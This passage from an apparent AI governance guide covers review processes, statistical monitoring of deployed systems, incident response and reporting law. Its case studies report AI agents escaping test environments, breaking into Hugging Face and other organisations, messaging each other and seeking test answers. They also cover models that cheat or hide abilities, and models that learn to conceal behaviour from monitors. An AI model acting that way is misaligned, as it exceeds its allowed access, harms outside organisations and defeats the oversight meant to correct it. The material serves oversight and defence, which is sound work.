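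Meanwhile, the supplier has to decide which systems may keep running. It should suspend a system immediately if there is good evidence that it is causing serious harm. It should also suspend one that could cause irreversible harm if nobody can show that a control works, unless switching it off would be more dangerous. Other systems can have permission to run until their review date. If that date passes without a review, the permission should lapse unless a senior manager renews it in writing.

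The tool that cleans up the medical register is an easy case, because suspending it only leaves some outdated entries on the list. The website assistant is harder, because customers now depend on it. The supplier can keep it running for questions about bills and pass every message about gas or medical equipment to a person. The supplier can review the meeting-notes tool later.

A long record without complaints is a poor reason to skip the review, because complaints miss many harms.

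### Do reviews take too long?

In September, EY (2026) published a survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, according to Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% said the company had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. Among companies that used formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems, and the reviews then changed deployment decisions.

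EY sells assurance services, and two executives from that side of the firm wrote its analysis, *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026). The 92% is therefore convenient for EY. It also counts companies rather than reviews, so a company that found one trivial problem in 50 reviews counts the same as one that found serious problems in all 50. The 47% is more persuasive because executives had little reason to exaggerate it. With 202 respondents, its margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

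Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, presents the bypassing as a weakness in compliance. Slow reviews probably contribute too. In a survey of 1,200 business leaders by OneTrust, which sells governance software, and the research firm Sapio, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. A third said staff had turned to unapproved AI because the approved route was too slow, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*.

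The 96% is weak evidence against review, because even a single project delayed by an afternoon would count towards it. The survey also doesn't measure how many delays prevented harm. The finding about unapproved tools matters more, because a review that drives staff to unapproved software makes the organisation less safe.

Technology leaders' impatience is also easy to overstate. Quinn reports in *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* that 85% of the 500 leaders polled by EY agreed that speed to market was more important than exhaustive vetting, but they might still accept a review lasting a day. It is more worrying that only half of firms in the same poll let their ethics and governance leaders halt unsafe projects.

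The complaint about delay is strongest when every change must go through the same committee. Suppose the energy supplier makes 60 changes a year to its AI systems and each waits 20 working days for approval, a total of 1,200 working days. Using three approval routes instead of one would cut that total to at most 175.

| Route | Changes a year | Who decides | Time limit | Longest total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
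| Standing approval | 40 | The owner, within written limits | Same day | None |
| Short review | 15 | The owner and a risk specialist | 5 working days | 75 days |
| Full review | 5 | The head of risk, after a meeting | 20 working days | 100 days |

A standing approval permits a class of changes in advance. For example, staff might be allowed to update the assistant's tariff documents as long as the assistant passes the usual tests and gains no new permissions. But changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together, as they did in the ChatGPT update, so the supplier can require a full set of tests after every tenth change and have the approval expire each year.

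Time limits need a rule for what happens when reviewers miss them. Automatic approval would let a manager get a dangerous change through by keeping the reviewers busy, while automatic refusal would let reviewers block a useful change by doing nothing. If the decision on a high-risk change is overdue, the supplier should keep the old version running and send the decision to the chief operating officer, who must approve or refuse the change within two days.

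Repairs should go through a faster process because delaying them can hurt people. If an outdated refund deadline in a document costs customers £600 a month, waiting four weeks to correct it costs them about £550. Staff should correct it immediately and have someone check the change afterwards.

### Signs of an empty review

Neely suggests asking when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision. "Never" is a bad answer, but it is weaker evidence of a failing process when there have been few reviews. If one system in ten has a problem serious enough to change the decision, there is a 12% chance that none of 20 reviewed systems has one, and a 4% chance for 30. Teams may also fix problems while preparing the evidence file, so the organisation should count changes made before the review meeting.

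Other signs are easier to spot in the records:

- the meeting took place after the launch date was public
- the test results all came from the supplier of the system
- the written reasons would fit any other system equally well
- every decision was "continue with conditions", and nobody can say whether anyone met the conditions
- staff who objected don't recognise their objection in the minutes

A nervous panel can stop useful systems on weak evidence, so a high rate of refusals doesn't prove that a review is good. The organisation can check a review by giving the same file to a second group that doesn't know the first group's decision. If the two groups often disagree, the outcome depends too much on who attends. If they always agree, the organisation can remove an important test result from a few files in a practice exercise and see whether anybody asks for it.

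## Monitoring a system between reviews

The energy supplier may review its website assistant every six months, but the assistant can start giving wrong answers the day after a review. Customers might ask about a new tariff, someone might edit a document, or the provider might change the model. To find out about wrong answers before the next review, the supplier has to monitor the assistant, which means measuring some aspect of it while customers are using it.

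### What people monitor and what gets in the way

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March as AI 800-4, brings together what practitioners and researchers know about this work. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and a mixed group of 157 developers, deployers, evaluators and academics. (The reported total is over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) The team sorted the statements from both sources into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these to the energy supplier.

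| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refund answers that match the current rules |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistently available | Minutes a day when the assistant doesn't respond |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Share of the register tool's mistakes that the clerk catches |
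| Security | Weakness against attack and misuse | Number of hidden instructions that the refund agent obeys |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Whether the chat window still tells customers they are dealing with AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether customers who can't use the chat window wait longer for help |

Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the papers, while the papers gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected human factors. That seems likely, and it matters because many organisations rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes.

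One obstacle to monitoring is a lack of trusted standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, how to measure it, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Deployers also can't see the inner workings of the models they buy, and developers often don't know what customers use a model for unless the customers report back. Privacy promises to business customers can prevent that reporting.

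Commercial pressure discourages monitoring. Developers want to release products quickly, and one participant pointed out that they have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Monitoring also takes computing power and qualified staff, who are hard to hire, and it costs most for agents that work on long tasks. Even a willing organisation can be slow. One participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study.

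The organisers invited people with an interest in monitoring and worked from notes, so the study shows which obstacles come up but not how often each one stops an organisation from monitoring. It also offers few solutions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, lists how often to monitor a system among the open questions.

An organisation can decide how often to check a system by considering how fast harm builds up. A faulty refund agent can lose thousands of pounds in an afternoon, so the supplier should check its payments every hour. The tool that cleans up the medical register makes about four mistakes a month, so a monthly check of its removals is probably enough if staff confirm each removal by phone.

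### Measures, baselines and thresholds

The supplier should start from its risk assessment and choose at least one measure for every serious harm. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. The assistant's software automatically records response times and the number of conversations, but neither figure shows whether a customer lost a refund.

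Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the support team's bonus depends on a low error rate, the team should not choose which conversations to check or decide what counts as an error.

A baseline is the normal level of a measure. A baseline drawn from six weeks of data will include the rush of questions after monthly bills go out, but not the change from summer to winter. If the assistant has always given wrong answers to 4% of customers who write in Spanish, an alarm that detects changes from the baseline will never go off. The supplier therefore needs two limits, one for a change from the baseline and one for the most harm it is prepared to accept.

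For each measure, the supplier should fix the threshold in advance, name the person who responds and decide what that person will do.

| Measure | Usual level | Threshold | Who responds | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in a random sample of 100 conversations a day | 1% | 13 in eight days | Head of customer support | Has staff check 200 more conversations on the affected subjects within a day |
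| Messages about gas that take more than a minute to reach a person | None | 1 | Engineer on call | Replaces the chat window with the emergency phone number |
| Total refunds the agent pays in a day | £2,700 | £4,000 | Shift supervisor | Checks the last 20 payments |
| Total refunds the agent pays in a day | £2,700 | £6,000 | Shift supervisor | Pauses the agent |

The two thresholds for refunds let the supervisor investigate a busy day without stopping the agent. A single delayed message about gas triggers action, because someone could die while staff wait for a pattern. If staff confirm that customers have suffered harm, the supplier's incident procedure applies.

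Someone also has to check that the monitoring works. A month without alarms may mean the assistant is doing well or that the software has stopped recording conversations. One way to detect a broken connection is to send a fake message about gas every day and alert the engineer if it doesn't reach a person.

### How many conversations to check

The threshold of 13 wrong answers comes from a calculation. The supplier wants to know if the assistant's error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling, which statisticians call 80% power. If *p*₀ is the usual error rate and *p*₁ the higher one, the number of cases it needs is approximately

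*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With error rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the part in square brackets is (0.1637 + 0.1178) ÷ 0.01, or 28.15. Squaring that gives about 790 cases, which takes eight days at 100 a day. In that time staff would normally find about eight errors, or about 16 if the error rate had doubled, so the alarm goes off at 13 errors.

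Since the number of errors in a period can only go up, staff can raise the alarm at the thirteenth error without waiting for the eighth day. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the thirteenth error would probably come on the second day.

Customers keep getting wrong answers in the meantime. The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month, or about 5,300 in eight days, so a doubled error rate would mean about 53 extra wrong answers. If staff checked only 20 conversations a day, they would need 40 days, and the total would reach about 270. Smaller changes take longer to detect. A rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 2,800 cases to detect, or four weeks at 100 a day.

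A random sample is particularly slow to show a problem in a small group. If 5% of customers write in Spanish, the daily sample contains about five of their conversations, and collecting 790 would take more than five months. The supplier should draw a separate, larger sample of Spanish conversations.

A measure with a 5% chance of a false alarm every eight days will produce two or three false alarms a year, even if nothing changes. With 20 such measures, staff would get almost one a week and might start ignoring them. Checking a second sample before taking drastic action and dropping measures that nobody would act on both help.

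### Drift in inputs and in performance

Drift is a change in a system's inputs or performance after deployment, and either can change without the other. If the assistant gets far more questions about frozen pipes in January and answers them all correctly, there is input drift but no performance drift. If the supplier then shortens its refund window again and forgets to update a document, customers will get wrong answers to the same questions they asked before. A chart of the questions would not show this performance drift.

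Input drift is easier to measure because nobody has to work out the correct answers. Banks often measure it with the population stability index. For each category, they subtract the old share from the new one and multiply the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old. The index is the sum of these products. The table applies the index to the subjects customers ask about.

| Subject | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
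|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
| Refunds | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Tariffs | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.165 |

By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 is a minor change and one above 0.25 is a major change. This total falls in between, and almost all of it comes from tariffs, so staff should check about 100 answers on tariffs before concluding that anything is wrong.

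The index does not account for severity. If messages about gas rose from 0.5% to 1% of all conversations, the change would add less than 0.004 to the index, even though the supplier would receive 100 more potentially dangerous messages a month.

### When the true outcome arrives late or never

To measure performance, staff need to know what the right output would have been. Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues describe this information as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

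Staff can misjudge the supplier's tool for predicting missed payments if they check its predictions too early. If customers who miss a payment usually do so within three months, staff can judge January's predictions in April but not March's. Counting March's customers as reliable because they haven't missed a payment yet would make the tool appear to wrongly flag far more people than it does. Staff should compare January's results with those of earlier months after the same three-month wait.

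For a quicker warning of missed payments, the people monitoring the system can look for an early sign, such as a first bill paid more than two weeks late. They should first check in older records how often a missed payment followed that sign, and repeat the check regularly because the relationship can change.

Sometimes acting on a prediction prevents anyone from finding out if it was right. When a flagged customer pays a deposit and never falls behind, the supplier can't tell whether the deposit prevented missed payments or the flag was wrong. It could waive the deposit for a random 5% of flagged customers and see how many miss payments. The supplier would bear the cost of this experiment, and the customers would benefit. But it would be indefensible to run a similar experiment by removing some homes from the medical register.

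A chat assistant's answers may have no later outcome to check them against, so staff have to judge a sample themselves. They can also look at how customers reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find failures from the way users respond. This is a good way to discover problems nobody had thought to test for, since a customer may write "that isn't what I asked" about any kind of mistake. But it gives a poor estimate of the error rate because, like complaints, it misses customers who believe a wrong answer. Pop-up surveys have a similar weakness. One participant in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore them and only unhappy users to reply.

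### Rare harms and false alarms

Random samples rarely catch very rare harms, so organisations use software to scan every conversation. Because these harms are so rare, even accurate software can flag far more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

Suppose 20 of a retailer's 200,000 monthly conversations, or one in 10,000, reveal another customer's personal details. A detector that catches 95% of these finds 19. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 199,980 conversations, it raises about 2,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

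Checking the alerts at three minutes each takes about 100 hours a month. If staff cost $20 an hour, the retailer spends about $2,000 a month, or a little over $100 for each leak it finds. That could be well worth paying if staff can still limit the damage. The more serious problem is that a person who sees about 105 false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

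A second check can help staff find the real cases. If it keeps 90% of them and clears 95% of the false alarms, staff get 17 real cases among about 117 alerts, or roughly one in seven. But the second check has to make different mistakes from the first, and a second language model with the same instructions may well misread the same conversations.

Only about one in 198,000 unflagged conversations contains a leak, so the retailer can't read a random sample to find out how many leaks the detector misses. It can instead add a few hundred invented leaks to a copy of the conversation records and count how many the detector finds. This will overestimate the share of leaks the detector catches if real leaks are harder to recognise than invented ones.

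AI reviewers of agents' logs also face a trade-off between missing cases and raising false alarms. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on logs that people had already checked for misbehaviour. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all the agents that cheated on a task and about 80% of those that hid their abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that these models aren't suitable when an organisation must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is.

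That conclusion holds only for fairly common behaviour. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the reviewer flags 14% of all sessions, the true share of bad sessions is (14% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 12%. But if one session in 1,000 is bad, the reviewer flags 5.08% of sessions, compared with 5% if none are, so even a slight error in the assumed false-alarm rate would ruin the estimate.

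AI reviewers can also be expensive and unreliable. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated an incident involving about 1,300 agent transcripts. METR found that one of its reviewers, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript. Two Claude models that Hall and Thompson tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. An organisation that replaces the model behind its monitor should therefore retest the monitor and check that the new model will review the logs.

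### Privacy and staff surveillance

Customers tell the energy supplier's assistant about debts, illnesses and who is at home alone. Monitoring can expose these details to people the customers never meant to tell. False alarms would lead the retailer's staff to read about 2,000 harmless conversations a month, so a more accurate detector would also protect privacy.

Removing names isn't enough to keep people anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and activity details can identify people, and that software for detecting personal information often misses sensitive material in chats.

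Summaries reduce the intrusion because they let staff see patterns without reading any messages. Software can group conversations by subject and report, for example, that 410 customers asked about refunds last week and 9% of them came back with the same question. To protect individuals, the software can leave out any group of fewer than 50 people, but that rule would hide all 20 of the retailer's leaks. Researchers who worked on Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity.

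Sampling limits how many conversations people read. When the energy supplier's staff check 100 of about 670 conversations a day, roughly 85% go unread. The supplier can use summaries to follow trends, a random sample with names removed to measure errors, and full conversations only to investigate alerts. Anyone who opens a full conversation should have to record a reason, and the supplier should delete the text once no investigation or legal duty requires it.

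Monitoring a system often means monitoring the staff who use it. For example, the log of the register clerk's eight-second approvals is valuable evidence. But if the clerk's manager responds by setting a one-minute minimum, the clerk can meet it by leaving each case open while doing something else. The supplier could then no longer tell from the log how quickly the clerk approves cases, and the clerk's review would offer no more protection than before.

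Agents' logs are just as revealing, because they contain the instructions that employees typed. The supplier should tell staff what it records and why, report results by team where it can, and keep the records out of appraisals. Otherwise some staff will probably switch to AI services on their personal accounts, and participants in the NIST workshops described such use as a blind spot.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

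AI developers also have to monitor agents that work inside their own companies. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that by March 2026 OpenAI was doing this for the agents that write its code. After each session, its GPT-5.4 Thinking model checked the agent's actions and reasoning for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. Because this check happens after the session, it can reveal a problem but can't stop the agent from causing it.

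In July, OpenAI reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. Tests before deployment had missed these failures, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new tests.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a more elaborate system with four automated layers. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. In the second layer, another model reviews the agent's behaviour. The third layer is an investigative agent, and the fourth is an automated investigation. People respond to what the system finds, with the aim of stepping in before an incident escalates.

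Monitoring in layers makes sense because serious misbehaviour should be rare. A check that uses little compute can cover a huge number of sessions, and slower checks that use more can then remove most of its false alarms. But later checks can't catch a case that an earlier one wrongly cleared.

OpenAI looks for such misses by testing the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat it. Testing on recorded incidents shows only whether the monitors catch failures somebody has already noticed, so audits are better for finding unknown ones. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers also found gaps in the system's coverage. They examined the system as it stood in July, before some of the changes OpenAI describes.

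If a developer trains a model by penalising whatever the monitor catches, the model may also learn to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it. Its logs would then look better even though its conduct had not changed. To keep agents easy to monitor, developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs, which researchers cited by Rao and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". A company in close competition will be tempted to reject this trade-off. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore sensibly combines monitoring with fixed tests and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

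The energy supplier can't put activation probes in a model it doesn't own. It can still record every action its refund agent takes, have a second model review the records, and have a clerk check suspicious payments. A one-hour delay on refunds would give the clerk time to cancel a bad one.

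## Responding to incidents and withdrawing a system

Suppose a woman phones the energy supplier because engineers have cut off the power at her father's home for planned work. His ventilator is running on its battery, and nobody warned the family. Two months earlier, the register clean-up tool had suggested removing the home, and the clerk had approved. The power comes back in time and nobody is hurt, but this is still an incident because the tool came close to causing harm.

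### From the first call to a tested repair

The person who takes the call has probably never heard of the clean-up tool, so a form for recording which AI system failed is useless at this stage. Call-centre staff need to find out whether anyone is in danger, send help, and pass the case to a duty manager who can look up which systems were involved.

The duty manager then judges how serious the incident is by asking what could plausibly have happened, whether it could happen again today, and to how many people. The actual outcome is a poor guide, since the father was safe only because the work finished before the battery ran out. The supplier's phone survey suggested that about 48 of the 4,800 homes it removes in a year still have the equipment, so dozens of other households are in the same danger.

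Containment means stopping further harm, even before anybody knows the full cause. The manager can restrict a system, return it to an earlier version or switch it off. The supplier should also put all 4,800 homes back on the register the same day, because switching off the clean-up tool would still leave the 48 homes off it. If planned work affects 2% of homes each month, engineers will make about 95 unnecessary warning calls a month, which will take less than five hours at three minutes each.

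People hesitate to stop a useful system on a suspicion, so it helps to have a default. OpenAI adopted one for its most severe alerts after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Staff who respond to these alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

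Repairs can destroy evidence, so before anyone starts them, somebody should copy the system's logs, instructions and model version, along with the data it used, and suspend any automatic deletion. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt an internal software service that its agents had overloaded, and the rebuild erased messages the agents had been leaving there for one another. The leaders handling the fault didn't know about the messages.

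The supplier should help the people affected without waiting for a complaint or the end of the investigation. It can phone the homes it removed, starting with those due for planned work, explain what happened, and repay anything a family spent because of the power cut.

The investigation should look for several causes, because the clerk's approval explains little by itself. The tool treated a change of account holder as a sign that the patient had moved, the clerk spent about eight seconds on each case, and nobody phoned the home. Other systems, such as the tool that predicts missed payments, may share the first fault.

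Investigators may need AI to read an agent's logs, but a commercial model's safety filters may block their requests. This happened to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, when it tried to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The providers' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The company advises others to have such a model ready before an incident, which is sensible for any organisation that runs many agents.

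Finally, the supplier has to check that the repair worked. Suppose it now keeps every home on the register until someone there confirms that the equipment has gone. It can visit or phone the next 300 homes it removes. As with the assistant's 300 test cases, finding no mistakes would be good evidence that the error rate is now below the old 1%.

### Who must be told, and when

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, defines these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can therefore count even if nobody is injured, but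 a near miss like the one at the father's home does not.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Starts 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Provider to the Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
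| EU and UK data-protection law | Organisation responsible for the data to its regulator | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | In force |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to the state | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
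| California's data-breach law | Business to the residents affected | 30 days | In force since January 2026 |

The start dates for high-risk systems come from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Some reference pages are out of date. For example, a widely used copy of *Article 73*, the relevant part of the Act, still gives August 2026. The exemption for systems already in use also covers the duty in Article 73.

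The reporting deadlines in Article 73 are maximums, and the provider must report as soon as it has established a likely link between the system and the harm. The time limit can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a deployer that takes a week to tell its provider may use up nearly half of the 15 days. A provider can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could hide the causes.

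Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents. The European Commission has told them that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The two American AI laws bind developers of the largest models, not the organisations that use them. California's definition of a critical safety incident largely requires death, bodily injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, so it is unclear whether the definition would cover an agent that breaks into another company's systems and steals passwords. Neither law requires an American retailer to report a wrong answer from its assistant, but state breach laws may require the retailer to notify people if the assistant leaks customer data. Customers can't correct a loss they don't know about, so an organisation should tell them even when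 no law requires it.

### Grok's faulty instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

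xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or explain how they had bypassed the review, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the new checks would work.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update made to its own software at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which had unexpectedly brought back old instructions not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremists. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI then paused the replies, removed the old code and restructured the system. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that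 praised Hitler* (2025) reports that the posts also led to a complaint to the European Commission over insults to Polish politicians, and that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content.

The checks promised in May dealt with employees bypassing review, so they offered little protection against an ordinary update that changed the instructions by another route. Change control has to cover everything that reaches the model. Before each release, software can assemble the complete instructions, compare them with the last approved version and block the release if any difference is unexplained. Testing the update on a few hundred hostile posts would probably also have revealed the fault, since users found it within hours.

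The response was also slow. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but the problem, which had begun at 11 p.m. the night before, lasted until 3 p.m. The chatbot therefore kept posting for at least three hours while staff looked for the cause. Pausing its replies would have inconvenienced X's users very little.

### The agents that left their test environments

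In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. Both companies had been testing how well their models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay inside closed environments.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest sign or incident | May | April |
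| Company works out what happened | 20 July | 24 July |
| Company discloses it publicly | 21 July | 30 July |
| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face, a customer's application on another cloud platform, and accounts on several other services | Three organisations |

OpenAI's agents got around the controls that isolated them, exchanged messages and went looking for the answers to their test. They broke into Hugging Face, took some private data and obtained credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had to rebuild computers, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging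 Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI took the main model involved out of use and paused some training. The company says that if its monitoring system had covered these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. But it is hard to excuse monitoring most of its coding agents and not the ones it was asking to carry out attacks.

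OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was connected to the internet although Claude had been told it wasn't. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

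Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. The two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents, which shows why an organisation can't wait for the people it has harmed to report a problem.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way past evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the revision. Other organisations should also date their first explanation and expect to correct it.

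Anthropic paused its cyberattack tests and stopped some training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that some high-risk training environments were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic also asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every test, monitor it live, and confirm that each task is solvable. OpenAI's experience gives good reason for the last request, since 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved.

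The European Commission's AI Office responded in October by sending OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of annual sales.

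The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption looks weakest for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it. Lawmakers presumably exempted testing because they expected it to stay inside the laboratory, but these tests reached outside it.

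### Near misses, blame and what changes afterwards

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with the overloaded service in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI now says some early signs should have triggered an earlier response. With a shared record of near misses and someone responsible for reading it, OpenAI might have connected the two events.

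Near misses also happen more often than injuries. Suppose one home a month loses power without warning because of the clean-up tool, and one in 20 of those cases ends in an injury. A supplier that records near misses will have its first evidence of the problem in about a month, compared with an average of 20 months if it records only injuries.

Public databases may separate incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it could occur. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes this distinction. Its machine-written entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classifies the Anthropic case as an incident on that basis. An organisation's own log should keep incidents and hazards together, because they often have the same cause.

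Staff won't report near misses if doing so gets them into trouble. If the supplier disciplines the clerk for approving the father's removal, other clerks will keep quiet about their own mistakes, and the supplier will still have a tool that makes four errors a month. American aviation dealt with this problem in the 1970s by having NASA, which can't punish pilots, collect confidential reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days.

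Software teams call their version a blameless postmortem, and Anthropic used the term for its own investigation. Someone who deliberately bypasses a review, as xAI said had happened in May, should still face consequences, and the approach should not protect the executive who cut the checking time to eight seconds. A workable rule is to protect people who make honest mistakes and report them promptly, and to investigate deliberate breaches and concealment separately.

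Many organisations discuss their incidents without changing their rules. In September 2026 the research company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 80% said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% (about 32% of the whole sample) had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

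IBM sells AI and consulting services, and it defines incidents broadly, from wrong decisions to security breaches. The 80% therefore doesn't measure how often AI causes serious harm. The 40% isn't necessarily a bad result either, since many incidents call for a software fix or better training rather than a new policy. It would be more useful to know how many organisations had checked that their fix worked.

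### Withdrawing a system

An organisation should withdraw a system if the risk is still unacceptable with every practical control in place, if the promised benefit never appeared, as in Amsterdam, or if nobody can maintain the system. The EU AI Act defines "withdrawal" more narrowly, as stopping further supply of a system, and uses "recall" for returning or disabling the copies that deployers already have. A deployer that hears of a withdrawal should therefore ask whether it has to switch off its own copy.

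If a system is dangerous, the organisation should stop it first and explain afterwards. Otherwise, it should give enough notice for the users who will find it hardest to switch. The organisation should test the replacement service at full load before the old one ends. If the energy supplier withdraws its refund agent, it will need the four people who can process 120 refunds a day by hand. They should do so for a week while the agent is still available as a fallback.

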